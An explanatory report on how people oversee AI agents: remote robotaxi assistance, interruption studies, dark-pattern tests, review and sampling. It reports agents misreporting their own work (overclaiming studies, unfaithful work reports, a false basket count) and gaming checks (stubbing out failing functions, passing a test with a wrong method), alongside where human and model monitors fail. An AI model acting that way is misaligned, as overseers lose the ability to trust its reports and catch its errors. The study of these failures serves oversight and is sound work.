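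Mozannar and colleagues argue that real people would help at least this much, because they can interrupt at any time. But the simulated user always answered immediately, which real users can't always do. The percentages are also out of date, because newer models do far better on such tasks by themselves.

The researchers also watched 12 people use the system. Several wanted the system to ask more questions when a request was vague. One would have liked it to start a restaurant search by asking about their budget and whether they were vegan. Six of the 12 saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, because they thought it carried little risk.

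### Robotaxis that ask for advice

Driverless taxis use this arrangement on a large scale. When a Waymo vehicle meets a confusing situation, such as a road closure, it sends a request to a remote assistance centre. Someone there looks at the scene and gives advice, and the vehicle decides what to do with it. According to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, staff don't passively watch live video, and the vehicle resolves most requests itself before a person responds.

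Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, including a US team that deals with collisions and emergency services. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) puts the fleet at some 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 for each assistant on duty. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

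The ratio shows that the vehicles rarely need much help at the same time, but it doesn't show how often they need help. Senator Ed Markey asked seven operators of autonomous vehicles about their remote staff and criticised their refusal to disclose the number of interventions. At any moment, some of the 3,000 vehicles will also be parked or charging.

The adviser's mistakes matter as well. All seven companies told Senator Markey's office (2026) that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the senator's findings cite a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle that casts doubt on this. A vehicle that follows bad advice gives the adviser more control than the word "adviser" suggests. The invoice agent faces a similar problem when the clerk says "yes, we ordered 120" but the order lists 100. It should show the clerk the order and ask again before it pays.

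### Watching and interrupting

A person watching an agent can intervene without waiting for it to ask a question. The largest study of how people do this is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, turned on full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more. Users with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user stops it.)

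Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures fit other explanations too. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may simply replace refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic points out, and people who reach 750 sessions are presumably those who trusted the agent from early on. At the time, the software asked for approval of every action by default, which pushed new users towards approving each one. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default, so the 40 per cent figure is already out of date.

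The reasons for stopping are more informative. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, and these were the most common reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
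| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrected the agent, so the interruption rate overstates how often people catch mistakes. Most of the agent's own stops were about information or preferences. Fewer than a quarter were requests for access or approval, which required a person's authority.

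Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and the gap grew as tasks got harder. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. That is encouraging for the asking rule, because an agent should ask when it is uncertain. But Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and the study did not test for either.

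Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so watching them took little effort. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which is longer than Cummings thinks people can stay focused.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. That share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent for complex ones, where watching is harder and more can go wrong. These figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

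Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 0.3 per cent of actions matched a pattern for commands such as deleting a whole folder. But if every action had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, 38 per cent of runs with 59 actions would include at least one irreversible action. The 0.8 per cent is also an average across jobs that differ widely. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where people can undo most edits. The invoice agent, by contrast, makes 200 payments in 3,000 tool calls, so nearly 7 per cent of its actions are hard to reverse, not counting emails.

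Anthropic saw these calls one at a time, so it could not follow other companies' agents through a whole run. It also could not see reviews outside its systems or reliably tell real work from tests, and it did not measure how many harmful actions people stopped or how many they watched and let through. Within Anthropic, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The models and the product improved over the same months, so the drop doesn't show that the interventions people no longer made were unnecessary.

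### Choosing what to watch

An agent's log usually scrolls past faster than anyone can read it. Passi and Singh therefore argue that software should show people a few cues that reveal a failure while there is still time to act. In their example from the fruit-fly laboratory, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (foot on the ground) or "swing" (foot in the air).

Tracking software had recorded the position of each of the fly's leg tips in every frame of a video. Before relying on any labels, the lead researcher looked at a plot of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, something has gone wrong at an earlier step. Another plot showed the leg's smoothed speed, with a line at 20 millimetres a second. Below the line the foot is on the ground,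 and above it the foot is moving. Shading marked the periods when the fly was walking, because the labels are meaningless while it grooms itself.

The alternating lines are a good cue because they let the researcher check the agent's work in seconds against a fact about flies that the agent had no part in choosing.

They still miss some errors. Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. An agent that passes data between the two without adjusting the numbering attaches every label to the wrong frame. The program runs without an error message and the lines still alternate, so the plot looks fine.

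The laboratory team set its agents tasks and examined the results rather than watching the runs live. The example therefore shows how to choose a cue, but not whether people watching a run would react to one in time.

The clerk could choose cues for the invoice agent in the same way. One might be the number of orders matched to more than one invoice, which should normally stay at zero. This cue would miss an error much like the one with the frames. Suppose a cleaning company sends a €400 invoice every week and the agent matches each one to the previous week's order. The amounts agree and no order appears twice, but the agent would accept an invoice for a week when the cleaners didn't come. The clerk would need a second cue, such as the gap between the order and invoice dates.

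How the software arranges the information also matters. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which analyses users' accounts of agents that failed them, recommends grouping actions by goals and sub-goals instead of listing them in the order they happened, and presenting updates as points where the user can step in. The clerk would see "paper order: 20 boxes too many, waiting for the supplier" rather than a list of 15 tool calls.

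### Taking over

Sometimes advice isn't enough, and a person has to do part of the task while the agent is paused. Magentic-UI shows the agent's web browser inside its own window. When the user clicks in the browser, the agent hands over control at once, and the user sees a notice to tell the agent about any changes. The agent continues after the user sends it a message.

For the invoice agent, a takeover of the paper order might go like this:

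1. The clerk pauses the agent. The software also holds any payment for this order that is already in the queue.
2. The clerk logs in to the supplier's website with their own password, which the agent never sees.
3. The software shows what the agent has done, what is still open and what it has promised the supplier.
4. The clerk arranges to return the 20 boxes.
5. The agent reads the order and the emails again before it continues, because its earlier picture is now out of date.

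Skipping any of these steps can cause an error. If the clerk doesn't know that the agent has already told the supplier the company will keep the boxes, the supplier gets two contradictory messages. If the agent doesn't check what changed, it may pay the original amount.

People disagree about the second step. Some participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study wanted the agent to know their passwords for convenience, while others wanted to enter them personally every time. Entering them by hand protects the passwords, but the agent can still act inside the account once the user has logged in. The software should therefore end that access when the agent no longer needs it.

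A person who hasn't been following the run is slow at step 3 because they have to work out what the agent did, why, and what it has left half-finished. One participant said that after missing the moment, "it's hard for me to go back". A clerk who watched the agent handle the paper order might need a minute to write to the supplier, but one who was doing something else has to read the invoice, the order, the warehouse log and the emails first, which might take ten. A clerk who no longer matches invoices by hand may also be out of practice.

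Stopping an agent takes much less knowledge than taking over its work. If an alert appears five minutes before the bank sends the day's payments, the clerk can't sort out the order in time but can hold the payment and read the file afterwards. A company should therefore make it possible for the clerk to stop one payment without understanding the whole case. Holding all the payments would also work, but people would hesitate to do it.

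Robotaxi companies limit takeovers differently, by keeping the vehicle slow. TechYes (2026) reports that Tesla told Senator Markey its remote staff occasionally drive vehicles at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, for example to move one out of a compromising position. Waymo says its staff can only prompt a vehicle to move, at 2 miles an hour. A low speed gives the remote person time to understand the scene. The typical one-way connection delay is 150 milliseconds from Waymo's US centres and 250 from abroad, so most of the delay is likely to come from the person looking and deciding.

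### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

Being able to stop an agent helps only if the person sees a reason to. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites built to mislead, for instance with a ticked box that gives away the user's data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on eight others. Every task contained one such trick. When overseeing Operator, participants watched recordings of it and could pause them, let them continue or skip the task.

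Averaged over the 16 tricks, people avoided 72 per cent when working alone and 85 per cent when overseeing the agent. In Tang and colleagues' table, oversight helped in 10 of the 16 tasks, made no difference in 4 and did worse in 2, although their text says it helped in 14. Only about 11 people met each trick in each condition, so the results for individual tricks are very uncertain.

The averages also don't show how the work was divided. In an earlier part of the study, Operator on its own had avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. A person's judgement mattered most on those five, and the overseers scored lowest on them.

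| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| A demand for personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Average of the five | 33% | 54% |
| Average of the other eleven | 90% | 98% |

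People did better with the agent on most of these five, perhaps because the pause made them look. But they still fell for nearly half of the tricks, so an agent can ask at the right moment and still get a bad answer if the person doesn't see what is wrong. The clerk would need more than "May I register with this supplier's portal?" to notice that registration is optional.

Some of the improvement came from participants abandoning the task. They often did this when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and the researchers counted the trick as avoided. Stopping is reasonable when the task is a scam, but a clerk who stops the agent whenever it does something odd will leave many valid invoices unpaid.

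Participants also tended to look only at what the agent had chosen, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. "I did not even see other ones," one said of the products the agent had not chosen. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent made its choices, and eight kept switching between its written plan and the web page and often missed actions. The interviews are better evidence for tunnelling than the questionnaire, in which people reported noticing no manipulation in 66 per cent of the tasks they oversaw and 59 per cent of those they did alone. That difference could easily be chance. Watching a recording of someone else's imaginary shopping may also have made people less careful than they would be with their own money.

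In a later experiment, 48 people oversaw agents on live websites under four strategies (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*). The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person. Strategy affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to more reliably than it affected whether they corrected the ones they saw. Under plan-based strategies, agents took fewer problematic actions, but people's ability to intervene when one appeared did not improve as much.

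Both effects matter. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 20 of 100 runs and people stop 40 per cent of these, leaving 12. The company could cut that to 6 by halving the number of harmful actions or by getting people to stop 70 per cent of them. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that preventing the actions is easier. In the Plan-Then-Execute experiment, letting people edit plans did not reliably help, but that experiment counted correct results, while Chen and colleagues counted problematic actions. The two findings are compatible because a plan can prevent problematic actions without making the agent better at its task.

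Based on participants' accounts, Chen and colleagues suggest that intervention also depended on whether people could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. No strategy scored best on every measure of how people felt about it. Adding human involvement is therefore a poor general remedy. A clear mark on the one invoice with new bank details will help the clerk more than a second hour of watching the agent.

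### How many agents one person can supervise

One of the main attractions of agents is being able to run several at once, and Mozannar and colleagues say the main limit on this is people's ability to oversee them. Many participants in their study wanted to leave agents working in the background, and one said that watching all the time "defeats the whole purpose".

If the agents do the asking, the limit depends on how often each one needs help, how long helping takes and how long a question can wait. Suppose each agent needs a person once every 50 minutes and each answer takes five minutes, including the time to recall the case. Each agent then takes up a tenth of someone's time, so one person could in theory serve ten. But questions don't arrive neatly one after another. If they come at random and vary in length, a standard formula for queues gives these average waits before the person starts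 on a question:

| Agents per person | Share of the person's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 45 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A robotaxi company has to leave its staff idle some of the time because a taxi blocking a junction can't wait 45 minutes for help. An accounts office can keep its clerk busier because an invoice can wait that long without harm.

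Sharing the questions also shortens the wait. By the same kind of calculation, two people who share 16 agents cut the average wait from 20 minutes to about 9 while staying as busy as before. Sharing works well for robotaxis, because someone new to the situation can understand a blocked lane by looking at it. It works less well for a month-long dispute with a supplier, because whoever picks up the question has to read the file.

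If all 3,000 Waymo vehicles drove at once and each request took 30 seconds of a person's time, the staff would spend half their time answering when each vehicle asked about once every 43 minutes. The 30 seconds is a guess, but it suggests that one person can cover 43 vehicles if their questions are short and infrequent. One person could not keep up with 43 agents that each needed five minutes of help every 50 minutes.

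Automated checks can lower the demand on people further. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has a mode in which software reviews risky actions, and it reports that only about 7 per cent of chats in that mode lead to any interruption. That frees people to run more agents, but a low rate is desirable only if the agent and the check still raise the questions that need a person's answer.

One person can answer questions from far more agents than they can watch. If a clerk looks at six agents in turn for two minutes each, and a bad step stays on the screen for one minute, the clerk has a one in four chance of seeing it. With 12 agents, the chance falls to one in eight. To catch more, the software has to keep bad steps visible for longer or delay their effects, for example by holding payments until the end of the day. Without such changes, someone overseeing a dozen agents mostly finds out about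 problems when an agent asks a question.

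## After the run: checking the result and auditing the record

Once a run ends, a person can accept or reject the result before it takes effect, reconstruct how the agent reached it, or check a sample of past runs to correct future ones. People often call all three tasks "review", but they take different amounts of time and prevent different kinds of harm.

After a run, a person acts as a gate only if the result needs their acceptance. For example, a manager might have to sign the finished list of payments before anything goes to the bank. Reconstructing a run from its trace doesn't delay the result unless the person does it before deciding whether to accept. Checking a sample afterward is the asynchronous form of being on the loop.

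At acceptance, the manager can stop only the actions that the software has held back. They can remove a payment from the list, but the emails that the agent sent to suppliers on Monday morning have already arrived.

### Accepting work that looks fine

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people judge finished work. Each of 36 participants with at least basic Python knowledge used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent produced correct code for two of the functions. For another two, its code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. For the last two, the checks failed and a comment explained why. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

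People readily spotted the failures that the checks exposed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over defective code, they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it, so a manager who asked how confident they were would have learned almost nothing about whether the defect remained.

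One function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, but testing a €50 charge followed by a €50 refund would have, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 people fixed this defect. Only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The 39 per cent is an average over six defects, and a different set could give a very different figure.

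Most people did check the code. The table shows how far they got with the silent defects.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for instance by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
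| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it another way | 2 |

General checks were the most common reason for missing a defect. For example, a manager might confirm that the payments add up to the total at the bottom. A targeted check would be to find a supplier who issued a credit note and see whether the agent deducted it.

People who fixed the defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the gap doesn't show that a slower review would have caught more. They also spent more of their time not typing (62 per cent against 43), so counting a reviewer's clicks and keystrokes would measure their care poorly.

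Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that someone who knows the suppliers should check the payment list.

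A recent failure may also make people briefly more attentive. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. The success rate also rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants saw how their earlier solutions had performed.

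These conditions differ from ordinary work, in some ways encouraging more scrutiny and in others less. Four of the six functions were defective at the start, which gave people far more reason for suspicion than a good agent would. But nobody lost money over a mistake, and one participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort.

### A clearer display

If people miss errors because the evidence is hard to find, a better display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies with 12 people each, all using the Magentic-UI prototype.

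The first study looked at the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three of the people noticed.

In the second study, people judged finished answers using one of three new summaries. They identified 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent took sensible steps, such as looking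 up the price, multiplying it by four and comparing the totals, without showing that it looked up the wrong price.

The third study combined the checklist with the full trace, so that clicking a requirement brought up the relevant step and screenshot. Each person judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. The counts below are derived from the percentages and averages in the paper.

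| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but they didn't find more errors. The two additional correct decisions came from accepting right answers. People using the old display were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. That difference vanished with the new display, so low confidence was no longer a useful warning sign. The groups are small, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

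The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand and followed the agent's trace even where it was wrong, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. The reviewer then saw that the checklist agreed with the trace, but only because it was copied from the trace.

Participants liked the list of assumptions, which included choices the agent made without instructions, such as picking the most common breed in a question about dogs. The invoice agent could list "assumed the 20 extra boxes make up for last month's shortage". A clerk who remembers last month can quickly reject that if it's wrong, but they can't compare a tick next to "quantities checked" with what they know.

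### Why the agent's own summary is weak evidence

The software records each tool call as it happens, but the agent writes its own summary. If the agent has misunderstood something, it may act on the mistake and then report it as fact. In the aquarium study's easier task, ordering a pizza, the agent wrote that it had put three items in the basket. The participant believed this, although the basket held two.

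Summaries leave out most of the work, as well as drifting towards plans that the agent has abandoned. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding sessions, the final report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that saw only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only broad types of action. Some omission is fine, since a summary is supposed to be short, but the reader can't tell whether the missing part matters, because reports were about equally incomplete whether or not the session later needed correction.

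An agent's report can omit serious gaps in its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to review a set of files. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 per cent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. In runs with misleading reports, the agent was also more likely to miss planted defects.

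Similar complaints come from ordinary users. About 10 per cent of the reports in *Babysitting AI Agents* involve an agent misstating what it had done. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, though it had reported otherwise. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 false or unsupported claims into four categories, which might look like this in an accounts office:

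| Category | Possible example from the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Misreported observation | "The warehouse logged 120 boxes", when the log shows 100 |
| Misattributed evidence | "The supplier confirmed the price", when the price came from the invoice |
| Overstated success | "All invoices paid", when two payments are still in the queue |
| Faulty technical explanation | "The bank was closed", when the account number was wrong |

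Those claims came from cases where a user challenged the agent and it then admitted the problem. They show what kinds of false claim occur, but not how often, and they leave out every claim nobody questioned.

A second model can check the summary against the log, but its verdicts are not reliable by default. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's verdicts with hand coding on 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that had been hand-coded as unsupported. Because of these errors, the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

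The summary is still useful as a list of things to check. If it gives a total of 187 payments worth €151,300, the clerk can compare both numbers with the bank statement in a minute. This works because the bank produces the statement and the agent cannot edit it. A spreadsheet that the agent filled in during the run would match the summary whether or not the payments went through.

### Reconstructing how the agent got there

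A correct result can come from a bad method. Passi and Singh describe a task from the fruit-fly laboratory in which an agent had to compare the flies' speed with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's rule was to average each fly's speed first and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly, for which it had plenty of data, to represent the whole group.

That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed the test. The team saw that the answer was what the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only when they reviewed the steps.

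This matters even to someone who cares only about the answer. Suppose five flies move at 8, 9, 12, 15 and 16 millimetres a second. Their average speed is 12, so an agent that measures only the third fly gets the right answer. On the next video, it might pick the slowest fly and report 8. The invoice agent could also copy the office rent from last month's invoice instead of reading this month's. It would pay the right amount until the rent changed, and nobody who checked only the amounts would notice the problem before then.

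Reconstructing a run takes a lot of reading, however. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The researchers asked it which two birth cities of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, that takes half an hour to read, and longer to understand. In many systems the record is also scattered across plans, tool calls and the agent's memory.

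Starting from a specific doubt and working backwards is usually better than reading the record from the beginning. If the company has paid for 20 boxes too many, the clerk can find the payment, then the tool call that proposed it, then the warehouse entry that the agent relied on, and compare that entry with what is on the shelf. That might involve four records out of several thousand. Passi and Singh recommend that developers let people click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also advise companies to secure access to the logs, and rules on how long they are kept, before adopting an agent. Otherwise, the company would depend on the supplier's goodwill after an incident.

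The drawback of working backwards is that it has to start from a doubt. Nobody would have a reason to look into the rent payment until the amount was wrong. When the method itself matters, as in science, someone has to examine it even if the result looks good.

Even a complete log may not show why the agent chose one tool over another or relaxed a constraint. The clerk could ask the agent, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be coherent and still wrong. The clerk can get better evidence by rerunning the case in a test copy with one fact changed. If the agent still pays for 120 boxes after the clerk removes the warehouse entry, that entry wasn't the reason for the payment.

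### How large a sample has to be

The clerk can't reconstruct every case, so the company has to decide how many to examine. Suppose 1 per cent of the agent's runs contain a failure. A randomly chosen run is then clean with a probability of 99 per cent, and the chance that *n* such runs are all clean is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

> 1 − 0.99ⁿ

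This first exceeds 95 per cent at *n* = 299. The number rises quickly as failures become rarer:

| Share of runs that fail | Runs to check for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The invoice agent makes only one run a week, so checking 299 runs would take almost six years. Sampling individual invoices makes more sense, and the same arithmetic applies. At five minutes each, 299 invoices take 25 hours to check. If the clerk checks 20 every Friday, the chance of seeing a failure in any one week is only 18 per cent, and it takes 15 weeks to get through 300. By then the agent will have processed 3,000 invoices and got about 30 of them wrong.

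The calculation assumes that the clerk recognises every failure in the sample. If the clerk noticed only 39 per cent of them, the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed silent defects, the company would need to check 767 invoices, which would take 64 hours. A company can estimate its own reviewers' rate by planting errors and counting how many they find. Without such an estimate, it cannot tell whether a clean sample means that the agent made few errors or that the clerk missed them.

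The sample also has to be random. If the clerk picks invoices that look odd, they will probably find more errors per hour but won't learn how often the agent fails. Sampling from the whole quarter is better than checking every invoice from one week, because a faulty price list might cause errors in only one week.

Even a good random sample is a poor way to find rare, expensive failures. If the agent receives one fraudulent change of bank details a year among some 10,000 invoices, a clerk who checks a tenth of the invoices has a one in ten chance of coming across it, and by then the money is long gone. Under the sample agenda, the clerk already checks every such request before payment, so the random sample is left for smaller errors that recur. The clerk can also miss a pattern in the sample, such as the repeated 1.5 per cent overcharge, unless they group the invoices by supplier.

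### Reviewing week after week

Checking 20 invoices every Friday is dull, and getting people to keep doing it well is a separate problem from deciding how many they should check. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight university tutors who oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and write comments on how it should have behaved. The students and the assistant had 2,493 interactions, far too many for the tutors to follow live.

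The tutors found the workload manageable, but they called the task boring, tedious and "like a chore". They mostly did not know whether their comments changed anything. The comments led to only one change in the assistant, in week nine, when the researchers used them to instruct it to keep its explanations short and give away less in its hints.

At the same time, the researchers added five features to the tutors' software:

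- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- an inbox with feedback on the tutors' comments
- a way to save conversations for later
- a way to message students

Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. The filter let them avoid the most repetitive conversations, and sharing gave them a sense of community. They also valued seeing the assistant change, but most still couldn't tell whether any particular comment had mattered.

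The software also couldn't settle what counted as a mistake. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another, and tutors asked for common guidance. Faas and colleagues argue that a display can show where reviewers disagree, but someone responsible for the system has to decide what the system should do. Similarly, the clerk and the manager can't estimate a failure rate from a sample if they disagree about what a failure is.

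The study included only eight tutors, who had the new features for about three weeks, and it didn't measure whether they found more errors. It concerned a chat assistant, but reading an agent's traces is probably at least as repetitive. The filter was popular, but records selected with it aren't a random sample, which a company also needs. The company could have the clerk check 15 invoices that the software picks at random and five that the clerk chooses, and calculate the failure rate from the 15. It should tell the clerk when a finding leads to a change, such as a lower price tolerance.

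### Checking half a million lines without reading them all

Some results are too large for anyone to read in full. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The old version had 535,496 lines. Up to 64 agents worked at once and finished in 11 days, adding more than a million lines. Reading those at one line every three seconds would take over 800 hours.

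Sumner relied mainly on comparison with the old program. Bun already had a large set of tests, written in a third language, so the same tests could run against both versions. On Linux they made nearly 1.4 million checks of the program's behaviour. The new version had to pass all of them, and the agents were not allowed to skip or delete any. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

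At least two other agents reviewed each piece of code before it went in, with instructions to find reasons why it was wrong. They did not see the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, so a persuasive justification could not sway them. In one case a reviewer found that the new code would free the same memory twice, although it had compiled without errors. Because the reviewers were also copies of Claude, they may have shared some of the writer's blind spots, which is one reason the tests mattered.

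Sumner still read a good deal, but selectively. Before the agents translated all 1,448 files, he had them try three. He went through the translation guide, checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and compared much of the old and new code side by side. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. When he asked them to get every part of the program to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long justification.

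Even so, 19 known regressions (things that worked before and then broke) got through. In one, a necessary line of code sat inside a check that Rust removes from the finished product, so the line ran in the version for developers but not in the version for users. In another, an agent had left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. Passing 1.4 million checks showed only that the program behaved correctly in the situations somebody had thought to test, so the developers who treat passing tests as proof are taking a risk.

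Sumner wrote this account himself, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. Willison (2026) calls the project "extremely sophisticated", so it is better evidence of what a skilled engineer can achieve than of what most companies should expect. The old program also defined the right answer in almost every case, an advantage that many tasks lack.

The company's past payments offer something similar for the invoice agent. Before letting it pay anyone, the company could run it on last quarter's 2,600 invoices and compare its decisions with the clerks'. If they differ on 60 invoices, the clerk can examine those in five hours, at five minutes each. Some of the differences will be the clerks' mistakes. The comparison would miss any error the agent and the clerks both made, and it can't cover a kind of invoice that nobody has sent yet.

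Sumner also added the new code to the project's main version before he was ready to release it, so that he had time to find and fix regressions. A company can't fix a payment after sending it, so for the first month it could have the agent prepare payments while the clerk still sends them, and keep a list of every payment the clerk had to change.

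## Keeping overseers capable and testing whether they catch errors

Oversight at any point in a run depends on a person who can recognise a bad payment and is willing to stop it. A company can give its clerk a stop button in an afternoon, but it is harder to ensure that the clerk can still use it well in five years, because the agent now does the work that taught the clerk what a bad payment looks like.

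### What a person needs in any position

Passi and Singh name four components of effective oversight: knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, observation of its steps as well as its results, control over what it may do, and the ability to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. The builders of the agents they observed concentrated on intervention and sometimes control. Passi and Singh suggest this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

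Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | How the clerk could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can change the system or its effects | The stop button works only after the bank has sent the money |
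| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the risk and how to avert it | The screen shows the amount but not the order |
| Self-control | Can choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive | The clerk's mind wanders after 180 ordinary payments |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | The clerk's bonus depends on clearing the queue by Friday |

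The first two conditions roughly cover Passi and Singh's four components. The other two concern the person, so better software can't fully supply them. Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective if the job is so uneventful that any normal person would stop paying attention, however conscientious the overseer is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links both conditions to job design. Stimulating work with some autonomy helps people stay attentive, and people who find their job satisfying are more likely to want to do it well.

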